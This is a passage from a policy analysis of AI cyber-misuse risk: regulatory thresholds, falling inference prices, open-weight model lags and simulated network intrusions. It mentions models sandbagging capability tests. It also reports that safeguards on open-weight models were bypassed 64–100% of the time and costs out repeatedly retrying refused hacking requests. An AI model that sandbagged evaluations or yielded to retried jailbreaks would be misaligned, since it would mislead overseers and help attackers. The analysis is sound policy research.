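Falling training costs create the opposite problem. If a capability takes a $1 billion programme to create today and the cost falls threefold a year, a follower could create it in three years for about $37 million, far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to serious risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest that strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models are conceivable but would endanger personal liberty, and they put more hope in protecting critical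 infrastructure.

Revenue, which California and New York already use, is easier to audit than research spending. But it is a worse guide to what a developer can build, since startups and open-weight developers may earn very little.

### Users and volume of inference

A rule based on the number of users would follow the scale of some harms quite closely. When a model serves hundreds of millions of people, a single flaw can affect all of them, even if the model has no especially dangerous abilities. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies such a rule to online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

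Heim and Koessler rate user numbers as easy to measure and hard to game, but only once a service is running. A developer can't know how many users a model will have before training it, and thieves can steal the model before it has any. A group planning an attack needs only one copy, and if it downloads an open-weight model, it doesn't appear in anybody's user statistics.

Counting inference compute has the same weakness. The 3.8-billion-parameter model takes 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP to write a thousand-token answer. Ten thousand times as much reasoning takes 7.6 × 10^16 FLOP, which one A100 chip could do in about four minutes at full speed, or in under seven hours at a hundredth of that speed. A larger model would need more, but any limit low enough to catch a single attacker would also cover an enormous number of ordinary customers. Better algorithms would make this worse, because they get more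 from every operation.

### Tested capabilities

Only a rule based on what models can do could cover a cheap copy simply because it is dangerous. Such a rule would also exempt harmless models, however much they cost. If capabilities could be measured well, it would resolve both complaints about compute thresholds.

Capabilities are hard to measure. Testers can show that a model has a capability, but they can't easily prove that it lacks one, because a different prompt or better software around the model might reveal it. Heim and Koessler rate capability tests as a better guide to risk than training compute but much easier to game. A developer could choose convenient tests, and the model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

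Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a rule would discourage companies from looking for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would bring heavy duties. Much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from developers' own tests, so this could leave everyone less informed. Requiring the tests in advance would remove some of the incentive to avoid them, but the law would then need another way to decide which companies must run them. It could use either training compute or company spending.

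Developers also need to know what result would trigger the rule. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If that's true, the administration is going well beyond the voluntary arrangement in the June 2026 order. Companies can't plan around an undisclosed standard, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally.

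A more practical problem is finding the cheap copies. Heim and Koessler's filter gives the regulator a short list of large models to test, and a distilled model from a small developer won't be on it. Regulators could look for these models themselves, since they can download and test any open-weight model without the developer's permission. They could start with the strongest and most popular. Testing would come too late to stop a model from spreading, but defenders would learn from the results which attacks had just become cheap.

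## Whether the price of dangerous work falls as fast

Epoch AI measured the 13-fold yearly fall in cost using exam questions, mathematics problems and game puzzles. Breaking into a company's network can take dozens of steps. Many attempts fail, and the attacker has to notice each failure and try something else.

The little evidence available suggests that the price of dangerous work falls more slowly than the price of exam answers. For network intrusion, the rate may no longer matter much because the price is already low.

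### Other estimates of the decline

In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT used the method closest to Epoch AI's. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged for them. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. It fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. They summarise the range as roughly 5- to 10-fold.

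The third benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is the most like real work because models have to fix reported bugs in real software. The cost on this benchmark fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models from nearly every major company. Adjusted for quality, the price of inference there fell about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. Almost all of the fall came from the arrival of new models rather than price cuts on old ones.

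Zhang and colleagues mainly study how quickly models lose customers. They find that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within about 12 weeks, and that developers typically stop serving a model after 16 months. Someone who wants the capabilities of an old closed model at a low price will therefore often have to buy access to a newer model, which comes with its own safeguards.

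*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest price decline of the estimates. It matches 21,024 list prices with a capability score built from 64 benchmarks, then uses a hedonic index, which estimates how prices change when quality is held constant. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Two months in 2025 account for half of the decline, and the index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

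| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Yearly fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a benchmark, best-value models only | 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on one marketplace | 2024–2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | Quality-adjusted list price per token | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |

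Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to Epoch AI's unit, but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen. The number of tokens each model needs per task came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices. Zhu writes that the data can't be used to test Epoch AI's result, so the paper doesn't refute the 13-fold figure.

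### Why the cheapest model falls faster than the market

Suppose four models can do a task, and using any of them costs $10. A company then releases a fifth model that does the task equally well for $1, and the other four prices stay the same.

Suppose four models cost $10 each and a new one goes on sale for $1. The lowest price has fallen tenfold. A market-wide index like Zhu's takes the geometric mean of all the prices on sale, which is (10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 1)^(1/5), or about $6.31, so it falls only 1.6-fold. An index that follows the same models from month to month doesn't change, because the four old models still cost $10. In Zhu's data, indices of that kind fell only 7% a year.

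Weighting prices by use brings the average closer to the minimum. If the new model gets 90% of the use, the weighted average is 10^0.1, or about $1.26, an eightfold fall. Zhu could weight prices this way for only 56 models in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and 21-fold when weighted by tokens. The sample is small and unusual, but it suggests that buyers who switch quickly may see prices fall about as fast as Epoch AI reports.

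An attacker needs only one cheap model, so for misuse the price to follow is the lowest at which any model can carry out the attack. The cheapest model that scores 75% on a science exam may be unusually good at exams and bad at hacking. *The Price of Progress* found that costs fell only a little over half as fast on average when all models were included, and suggests that developers of the other models were aiming for something other than a cheap score on these tests.

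The choice between minimum and average doesn't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. Price per token probably misses part of the decline because newer models can reach a given score with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%, while in December a newer one needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost almost three times as much each, but the total cost still fell about threefold.

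### Which savings reach someone with a private copy

Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware, some from better algorithms, and some from competition that leads companies to charge less. To separate these causes, Gundlach and his colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware costs gives the part due to better algorithms. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight ones gives the part due to competition.

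The factors in each column of this table multiply to give the total:

| Cause | GPQA Diamond, yearly fall | Competition mathematics, yearly fall | Helps someone running their own copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | Yes, once they can rent or buy them |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold | Mostly only if someone publishes a model that uses them |
| Competition, including thinner margins and any subsidy | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold | No |
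| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold | |

"Algorithms" here means everything the hardware figure doesn't account for, including better training data, distillation, shorter reasoning and more efficient software for serving a model. The estimate is also rough, with a 90% interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold for GPQA Diamond.

This method can't distinguish a company that accepts a thinner profit margin from one that sells at a loss, since both reduce the price without reducing the cost. Zhu warns that list prices may be far from costs in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing. Companies that host open-weight models could also be selling at a loss, in which case subsidies account for some of the apparent algorithmic progress.

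For someone running a private copy of a model, chips and algorithms together cut the cost about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 today would cost $100 in three years, rather than the 1.8 years it would take at 13-fold a year. The three-year figure assumes that developers keep publishing better models. With today's model and better chips alone, the same drop would take about 13 years.

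If these rates also apply to Epoch AI's data, a factor of about 2.8 a year remains unexplained after accounting for chips and algorithms. Competition is one possible explanation, since it accounted for a factor almost as large on the mathematics problems. But algorithms may have improved faster on Epoch AI's benchmarks.

### Models that have seen the test

A model's training text can include benchmark questions and their answers, and its score will then overstate its real ability. Researchers call this contamination. If newer, cheaper models were trained on more of the questions than older ones were, the price of a given score will fall faster than the price of the ability that the score is supposed to measure.

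Zhu checked the benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six of the nine that could be checked worked differently for models released in different years. Contamination would cause this, but so could other differences between models from different years. Leaving out the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models. But when Zhu didn't adjust the capability scores for measurement error, leaving them out reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold, because the index depends on how far apart models are, which a ranking doesn't show. With Zhu's main method of handling measurement error, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance.

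So contamination might account for a large part of the decline or very little of it. Denain concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of distilled models, which tend to do especially well on them and to be brittle elsewhere. He also expects that models below a certain size can't handle long tasks, however well developers distil them. If he's right, the price of answering exam questions could keep falling after the price of intrusion had stopped falling.

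### Do long tasks get cheaper?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the rule for trading training against inference, suspects that the cost of long tasks is rising. His *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take people. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of such a task by its length to get an hourly rate for each model.

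The models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most economical, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half, and failed half of them. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that new abilities may arrive at prices few people would pay, so forecasts based on ability alone will be too early.

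Ord had data on only a few models, and METR had estimated some of the OpenAI prices. His method probably also overstates the hourly rates, because it divides the spending limit shown on the chart by the model's time horizon. That limit applies to every task, and a model needs a high limit to complete tasks well beyond its horizon. Those successes raise the horizon, but the calculation still makes a typical task look more expensive than it was.

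Denain replied that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis couldn't measure how much cheaper each capability later became. He estimates that the cost of a given capability falls about 5- to 10-fold a year.

They are mostly talking about different prices. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell while the cost of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A criminal who needs one particular capability benefits from the falling price, while a government that always wants the strongest model pays the rising one. But Denain's worked example, FrontierMath, is a mathematics benchmark, so it doesn't settle how fast long tasks get cheaper after a model first manages them.

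The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running the same hacking tests on older and newer models. On short tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. At that pace, the price would fall about 15-fold in a year. In another comparison, the price fell from $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later.

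The institute also ran the models on a simulated 32-step attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and cost about $46 per run instead of $85. At that rate, the cost falls a little under threefold a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks at about a forty-fifth of the cost. On the simulated attack it cost only $1.19 per run, but it didn't get as far as Opus 4.5, so that price doesn't show how much the cost of matching Opus 4.5 fell.

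This would make sense if cheap models were better at short tasks than at long ones. But the comparison involves very few models, and the institute treats its results on long attacks as weaker evidence. Another model might have got as far as Opus 4.5 for less than $46, in which case the true price fell faster.

### A simulated network for $168

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. The network has stronger security than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders didn't deliberately leave a way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure. The models solved it the first time the institute tested them,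 so they are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

| Model | Outcome | Median cost | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the $120 an hour Ord's chart uses for a software engineer, $168 would pay for 84 minutes of human work. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do the task at all, and GPT-6 Astra could do it for $429, which goes against Ord's expectation that new abilities will be impractically expensive at first.

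The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against misuse for hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. So $168 is the price of the computation under these conditions, and a real attack on a defended company would probably cost more and might fail.

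An attacker also has expenses that don't depend on the price of tokens, such as choosing a target, getting around safeguards, hiding from the police and turning stolen access into money. Suppose these cost $10,000 and the AI costs $168. If inference became 13 times cheaper, the AI would cost $13, but the whole operation would cost only 1.5% less. Once the AI is a small part of the total cost, the price of dangerous work can't fall nearly as fast as the price of inference.

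The same arithmetic applies to biology, perhaps more strongly. An AI system can find out within seconds whether a step in a hacking test has worked, but testing a laboratory plan takes materials, equipment and time, and these costs don't fall with the price of tokens. The institute priced only hacking tasks, and it warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities.

Price still holds back very large projects. *OpenAI Says a Cyber Pipeline Racks Up $1.2 Million in API Costs* (Pearl, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that searches for security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, and writes patches for them. One run cost $1,213,430 and found 948 serious flaws, or about $1,280 per flaw. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the same run would cost $1,000 in under three years. At the slower rate from the institute's 32-step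 attack, reaching that price would take between six and seven years.

A further fall in price matters much less for an attack that already costs $168. Many criminals can afford that, and a drop to $13 would add few who couldn't. They still need a model that will do the work. The institute stresses that its results don't reflect the public versions, which have their safeguards on. OpenAI says that in its own tests of attempts to get around hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

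That still lets through about one request in twelve. Cheap tokens make repeated attempts affordable, but every attempt goes through an account that OpenAI can monitor, and the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. An attacker is therefore more likely to run out of usable accounts than money. Someone with a downloaded model of the same ability would not face this constraint, because they would not need an account.

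## How soon a capability is available outside its developer's control

Suppose an attack takes 20 requests of the kind a hacking safeguard should stop, and each has the 8.5% chance of getting through that OpenAI's figure for Astra implies. An attacker who simply retries would need about 235 attempts, and roughly 215 of them would fail. At 20 cents each, the attempts cost $47. A 13-fold fall in price would bring that below $4, but OpenAI would still have 215 refused requests in its logs. (A real attacker might need fewer, because a trick that works once may work again.)

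So a developer can sell a capability cheaply to millions of customers while criminals still struggle to use it. This requires effective safeguards, and those on downloadable models mostly fail. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

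Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but testers that don't compete with Z.ai found similar problems in the previous version, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, the AI Security Institute simply repeated the request a few times.

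In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so they could gain a lot from a private AI agent that helps with many tasks. He imagines people managing teams of hacking agents during a break-in "between trips to the coffee machine".

### Measured lags

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

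By 3 December, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases don't show a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The lag at release applies only to a model's highest score, so 64 days is the shortest wait for anything new that K3.1 Pro could do. Kimi K3 matched a closed model from about late April. If no other open model improved on K3 in the meantime, a capability slightly too advanced for K3 could have been available in closed models since April but not in open ones until November, more than six months later.

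In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models' cybersecurity capabilities using a version of Epoch AI's capability index built from hacking tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two GPT models were six to seven months old when Epoch AI published the comparison in October, but only four to five months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Stewart warns that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

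The AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and the seven-month figure comes from the simulated 32-step attack.

The institute's latest comparison, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), uses three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi matched Mythos 5, though neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. The institute concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while the capability available to everyone has risen.

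CAISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with closed models. It was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Fasano and colleagues report that in September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

This table puts the estimates on the same clock, counting from a closed model's release to the publication of weights that match it:

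| Open-weight model | Tester | Lag on general tests | Lag on hacking tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | 6 months | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AI Security Institute | – | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on simulated networks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Raschka | 3 months | – |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry | – | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Raschka (general), AISI (hacking) | 2 months | 5 months on simulated networks |
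| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | Raschka | 6 months | – |

All these lags start when a developer releases or announces a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag from when a capability first existed is probably longer.

### Why general and hacking tests disagree

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is longer than Raschka's three partly because Epoch AI published it a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so it compared an older open model with the frontier.

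Developers also make different choices about how well their models can hack. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot, by contrast, measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). A model can therefore be close to the frontier in general but further behind in hacking.

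Kimi K3, another such model, was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index, but it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American hacking assessment, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The two governments' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can build a complete exploit when it already knows about the flaw.

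CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, however, show a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, so hacking does not always spread later. An attacker will pick whichever open model is best at hacking, so one developer that trains an open model for it is enough to shorten the lag for everyone.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten when they are private. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or on similar ones. Open models may therefore be further behind in real work than their public scores suggest. When Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, which the best closed models handled well.

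Small differences in method can also change the estimated lag by months. In a comment on the same post, a reader calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro could count as five months behind one group of closed models or eight to nine months behind another that had crossed the same score threshold, and the person who replied agreed.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of Epoch AI found that open models have trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag. There is much less evidence about biology, but SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models there too.

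### What it takes to run one

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people own a computer that can run it. The model has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 3,000 gigabytes and needs at least 38 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each cuts that to 19 chips, but can make a model slightly less accurate.

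Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so a user would rent 24 or 40. This is roughly what that costs at the $1.80 an hour per chip that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, and at the 2025 purchase price of about $31,000 per chip:

| Model | Bytes per parameter | H100s | Hourly rent | Purchase price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (3 trillion parameters) | 1 | 40 | $72 | $1.25 million |
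| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ½ | 24 | $43 | $750,000 |
| Amazon Ergo (1.1 trillion parameters) | 1 | 16 | $29 | $500,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | ½ | 8 | $14 | $250,000 |

These are minimum figures, because long texts require extra memory and the assumed hourly rate is low. Still, a criminal group could rent enough chips to run K3.1 Pro for a day for about $1,000. Buying the chips would cost far more but would not involve a cloud company. Stored at one byte per parameter, Ergo just fits on 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep without monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty.

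Models that can run on a home computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A high-end card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each. That is about a fiftieth of K3.1 Pro's parameter count, so home users depend on developers fitting the same ability into much smaller models.

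If the 2025 finding also holds for hacking, then by about April 2027 a model running on a home graphics card should match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It may take longer, because the finding predates the models that carry out long attacks, and Denain expects small models to struggle with long tasks.

### What shortens the lag

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the work that went into a stronger model. American companies say Chinese developers rely on it, and a quiet period for Chinese models in August and September 2026 seemed to support that claim. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), writes that the quiet period followed stronger defences against distillation at Anthropic, action by three US security agencies, and OpenAI's first public report on distillation.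 Some observers concluded that the Americans had cut off the means by which open models were advancing.

She Zongming calls K3.1 Pro the most direct counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model while those defences were in place. Moonshot says Kimi K3's progress came from its own design, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training) and new ways of handling long texts. This is a good argument against the claim that Chinese developers can only copy. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it may retain whatever K3 learned before the defences got stronger. Moonshot might also have improved the model more without the defences.

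GLM-5.3 is better evidence that a follower can gain a dangerous skill without a stronger model to copy. On its download page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to later training. Its results on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, and Z.ai says the skill grew faster than expected. A model can practise hacking on its own because a computer can check whether an attack worked. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to leave this kind of training out of their count of compute.

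Published methods also help followers, who can skip the experiments that failed. If a developer has removed a model's hacking ability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, anyone with enough chips may be able to restore it by downloading the weights and training the model further on hacking tasks.

Theft would cut the lag to almost nothing for the thief. The theft might not appear in the measured lags, because a government or criminal group that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

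### What lengthens it

Closed developers can delay the spread of a capability by withholding a model, which also keeps others from training their own models on its answers. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it expected other models to acquire the same ability. Z.ai published a model with similar abilities less than five months later.

Open-weight developers now delay too, but for much less time. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and at first gave access only to selected security partners, Axios reported. Fasano and colleagues later bypassed those safeguards at least 64% of the time. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service for 12 days before publishing its weights. Two weeks is enough to test a model and warn some software makers, but not enough for most organisations to secure their networks.

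Restricted access to chips may cause a longer delay. Chinese companies can't freely import the best American chips, so they have rented time on them in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely.

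Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing weights and each of its models came out two months behind the frontier. With a release every six months, its latest model's lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release and average five. With a release every 12 months, the lag would grow from two months to 14 and average eight. If fewer chips also made each new model weaker, the lag would be even longer.

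But Amazon, like Moonshot, has released an open-weight model. Ergo was about six months behind the frontier when Amazon published its weights, and the rule doesn't restrict Amazon's use of chips. As long as American companies keep publishing models like Ergo, controls on Chinese companies can delay open-weight capabilities by only a few months. The controls could delay hacking ability for longer if the American models are worse at hacking.

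A shortage of chips can also encourage a company to publish a model's weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own chips, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The new rule might therefore slow Moonshot's training while giving the company more reason to release the models it has trained.

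### Tabarrok's argument

If Tabarrok is right that cheaper closed models reduce the threat from open ones, it is because open models are no longer certain to be the cheaper option.

A company choosing on price and quality has no overwhelming reason to pick the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro over its closed competitors. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much but scored slightly higher on Artificial Analysis' index (58 against 55).

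The AI Security Institute found open models much cheaper than closed ones on hacking tasks, but it compared them with closed models released months earlier. Tabarrok would say, fairly, that they should be compared with today's cheap closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain a larger share of repetitive automated work, while closed developers will stay ahead where they can train on user feedback. If that forecast is right, closed models could easily keep most of the market.

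Market share is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, though. Someone planning an attack needs only one copy of a capable model, preferably without safeguards or logs. They could still download one if open models had only 1% of the market. A lower price for GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't help them if OpenAI refuses the request.

Cheaper closed models could reduce misuse indirectly if they took so many customers from open-weight developers that those developers stopped publishing weights. This hasn't happened yet, and companies such as Amazon don't depend on selling access to one model.

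Falling prices can also help open models catch up through distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. A billion tokens of answers would cost $40,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's output price and $1,200 at GPT-5.6 Luna's. Developers of open models would prefer Fable's answers, because the strongest models are the best to distil from. But if prices keep falling, answers as good as Fable's will soon cost much less, and the main obstacle for these developers will be getting past the checks against distillation.

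### From a closed model to a $100 attack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August. In October, Ament, Edelman, Barry and four colleagues reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users.

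The formula for waiting times then gives a date for the same attack at $100, a tenth of the price. The answer depends on which savings reach the attacker:

| Step | Date |
| --- | --- |
| A closed model first builds exploits on its own | April 2026 |
| An open-weight model with similar ability | Late August 2026 |
| A demonstrated attack for about $1,000 | October 2026 |
| The same attack for $100, if the cost falls 13-fold a year | September 2027 |
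| The same attack for $100, if it falls 4.6-fold a year (better chips and algorithms only) | Spring 2028 |
| The same attack for $100, with GLM-5.3 itself and better chips only | About 2033 |

The 4.6-fold rate is probably the best guide for a private copy. The timeline combines two slightly different abilities, and turning a published fix into an attack is easier than finding an unknown flaw. GLM-5.3 also scored a little below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. The lag in matching everything Mythos Preview could do was therefore somewhat longer than four to five months.

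The last three rows hardly matter for organised criminals, who can already afford $1,000 but had to wait for the weights to become available. A lower price mainly extends access to people with very little money, such as teenagers experimenting at home, who will also find it easier to use a model that fits on their own graphics card.

The same reasoning gives a forecast for Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra broke into for $429. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stays between four and seven months, the first open-weight model able to break into the network should appear between January and April 2027. If that model is as large as K3.1 Pro and takes 15.4 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, renting 24 chips for that long would cost about $670. This is four times what the institute paid for GPT-6.2 Astra, but an attacker wouldn't need OpenAI's permission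 to run the model.

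## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A company worried about that $670 attack could rent the same chips first, run the model against its own network and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Falling prices make both the attack and the defense cheaper. Who gains more depends on what each side has to do besides running the model.

In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Epoch AI explains that an attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and reports a major advance in building exploits. A software maker can fix a flaw without exploiting it, so that advance probably helps attackers more.

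After AI finds a flaw, the software maker still has to confirm that it is real, then write and test a fix, and users have to install it. Suppose finding a flaw costs $1,000 in inference and fixing it costs $1,000 in staff time. If inference becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $2,000 to about $1,077, so the same budget covers less than twice as many flaws. Attackers' other expenses limit their savings in the same way.

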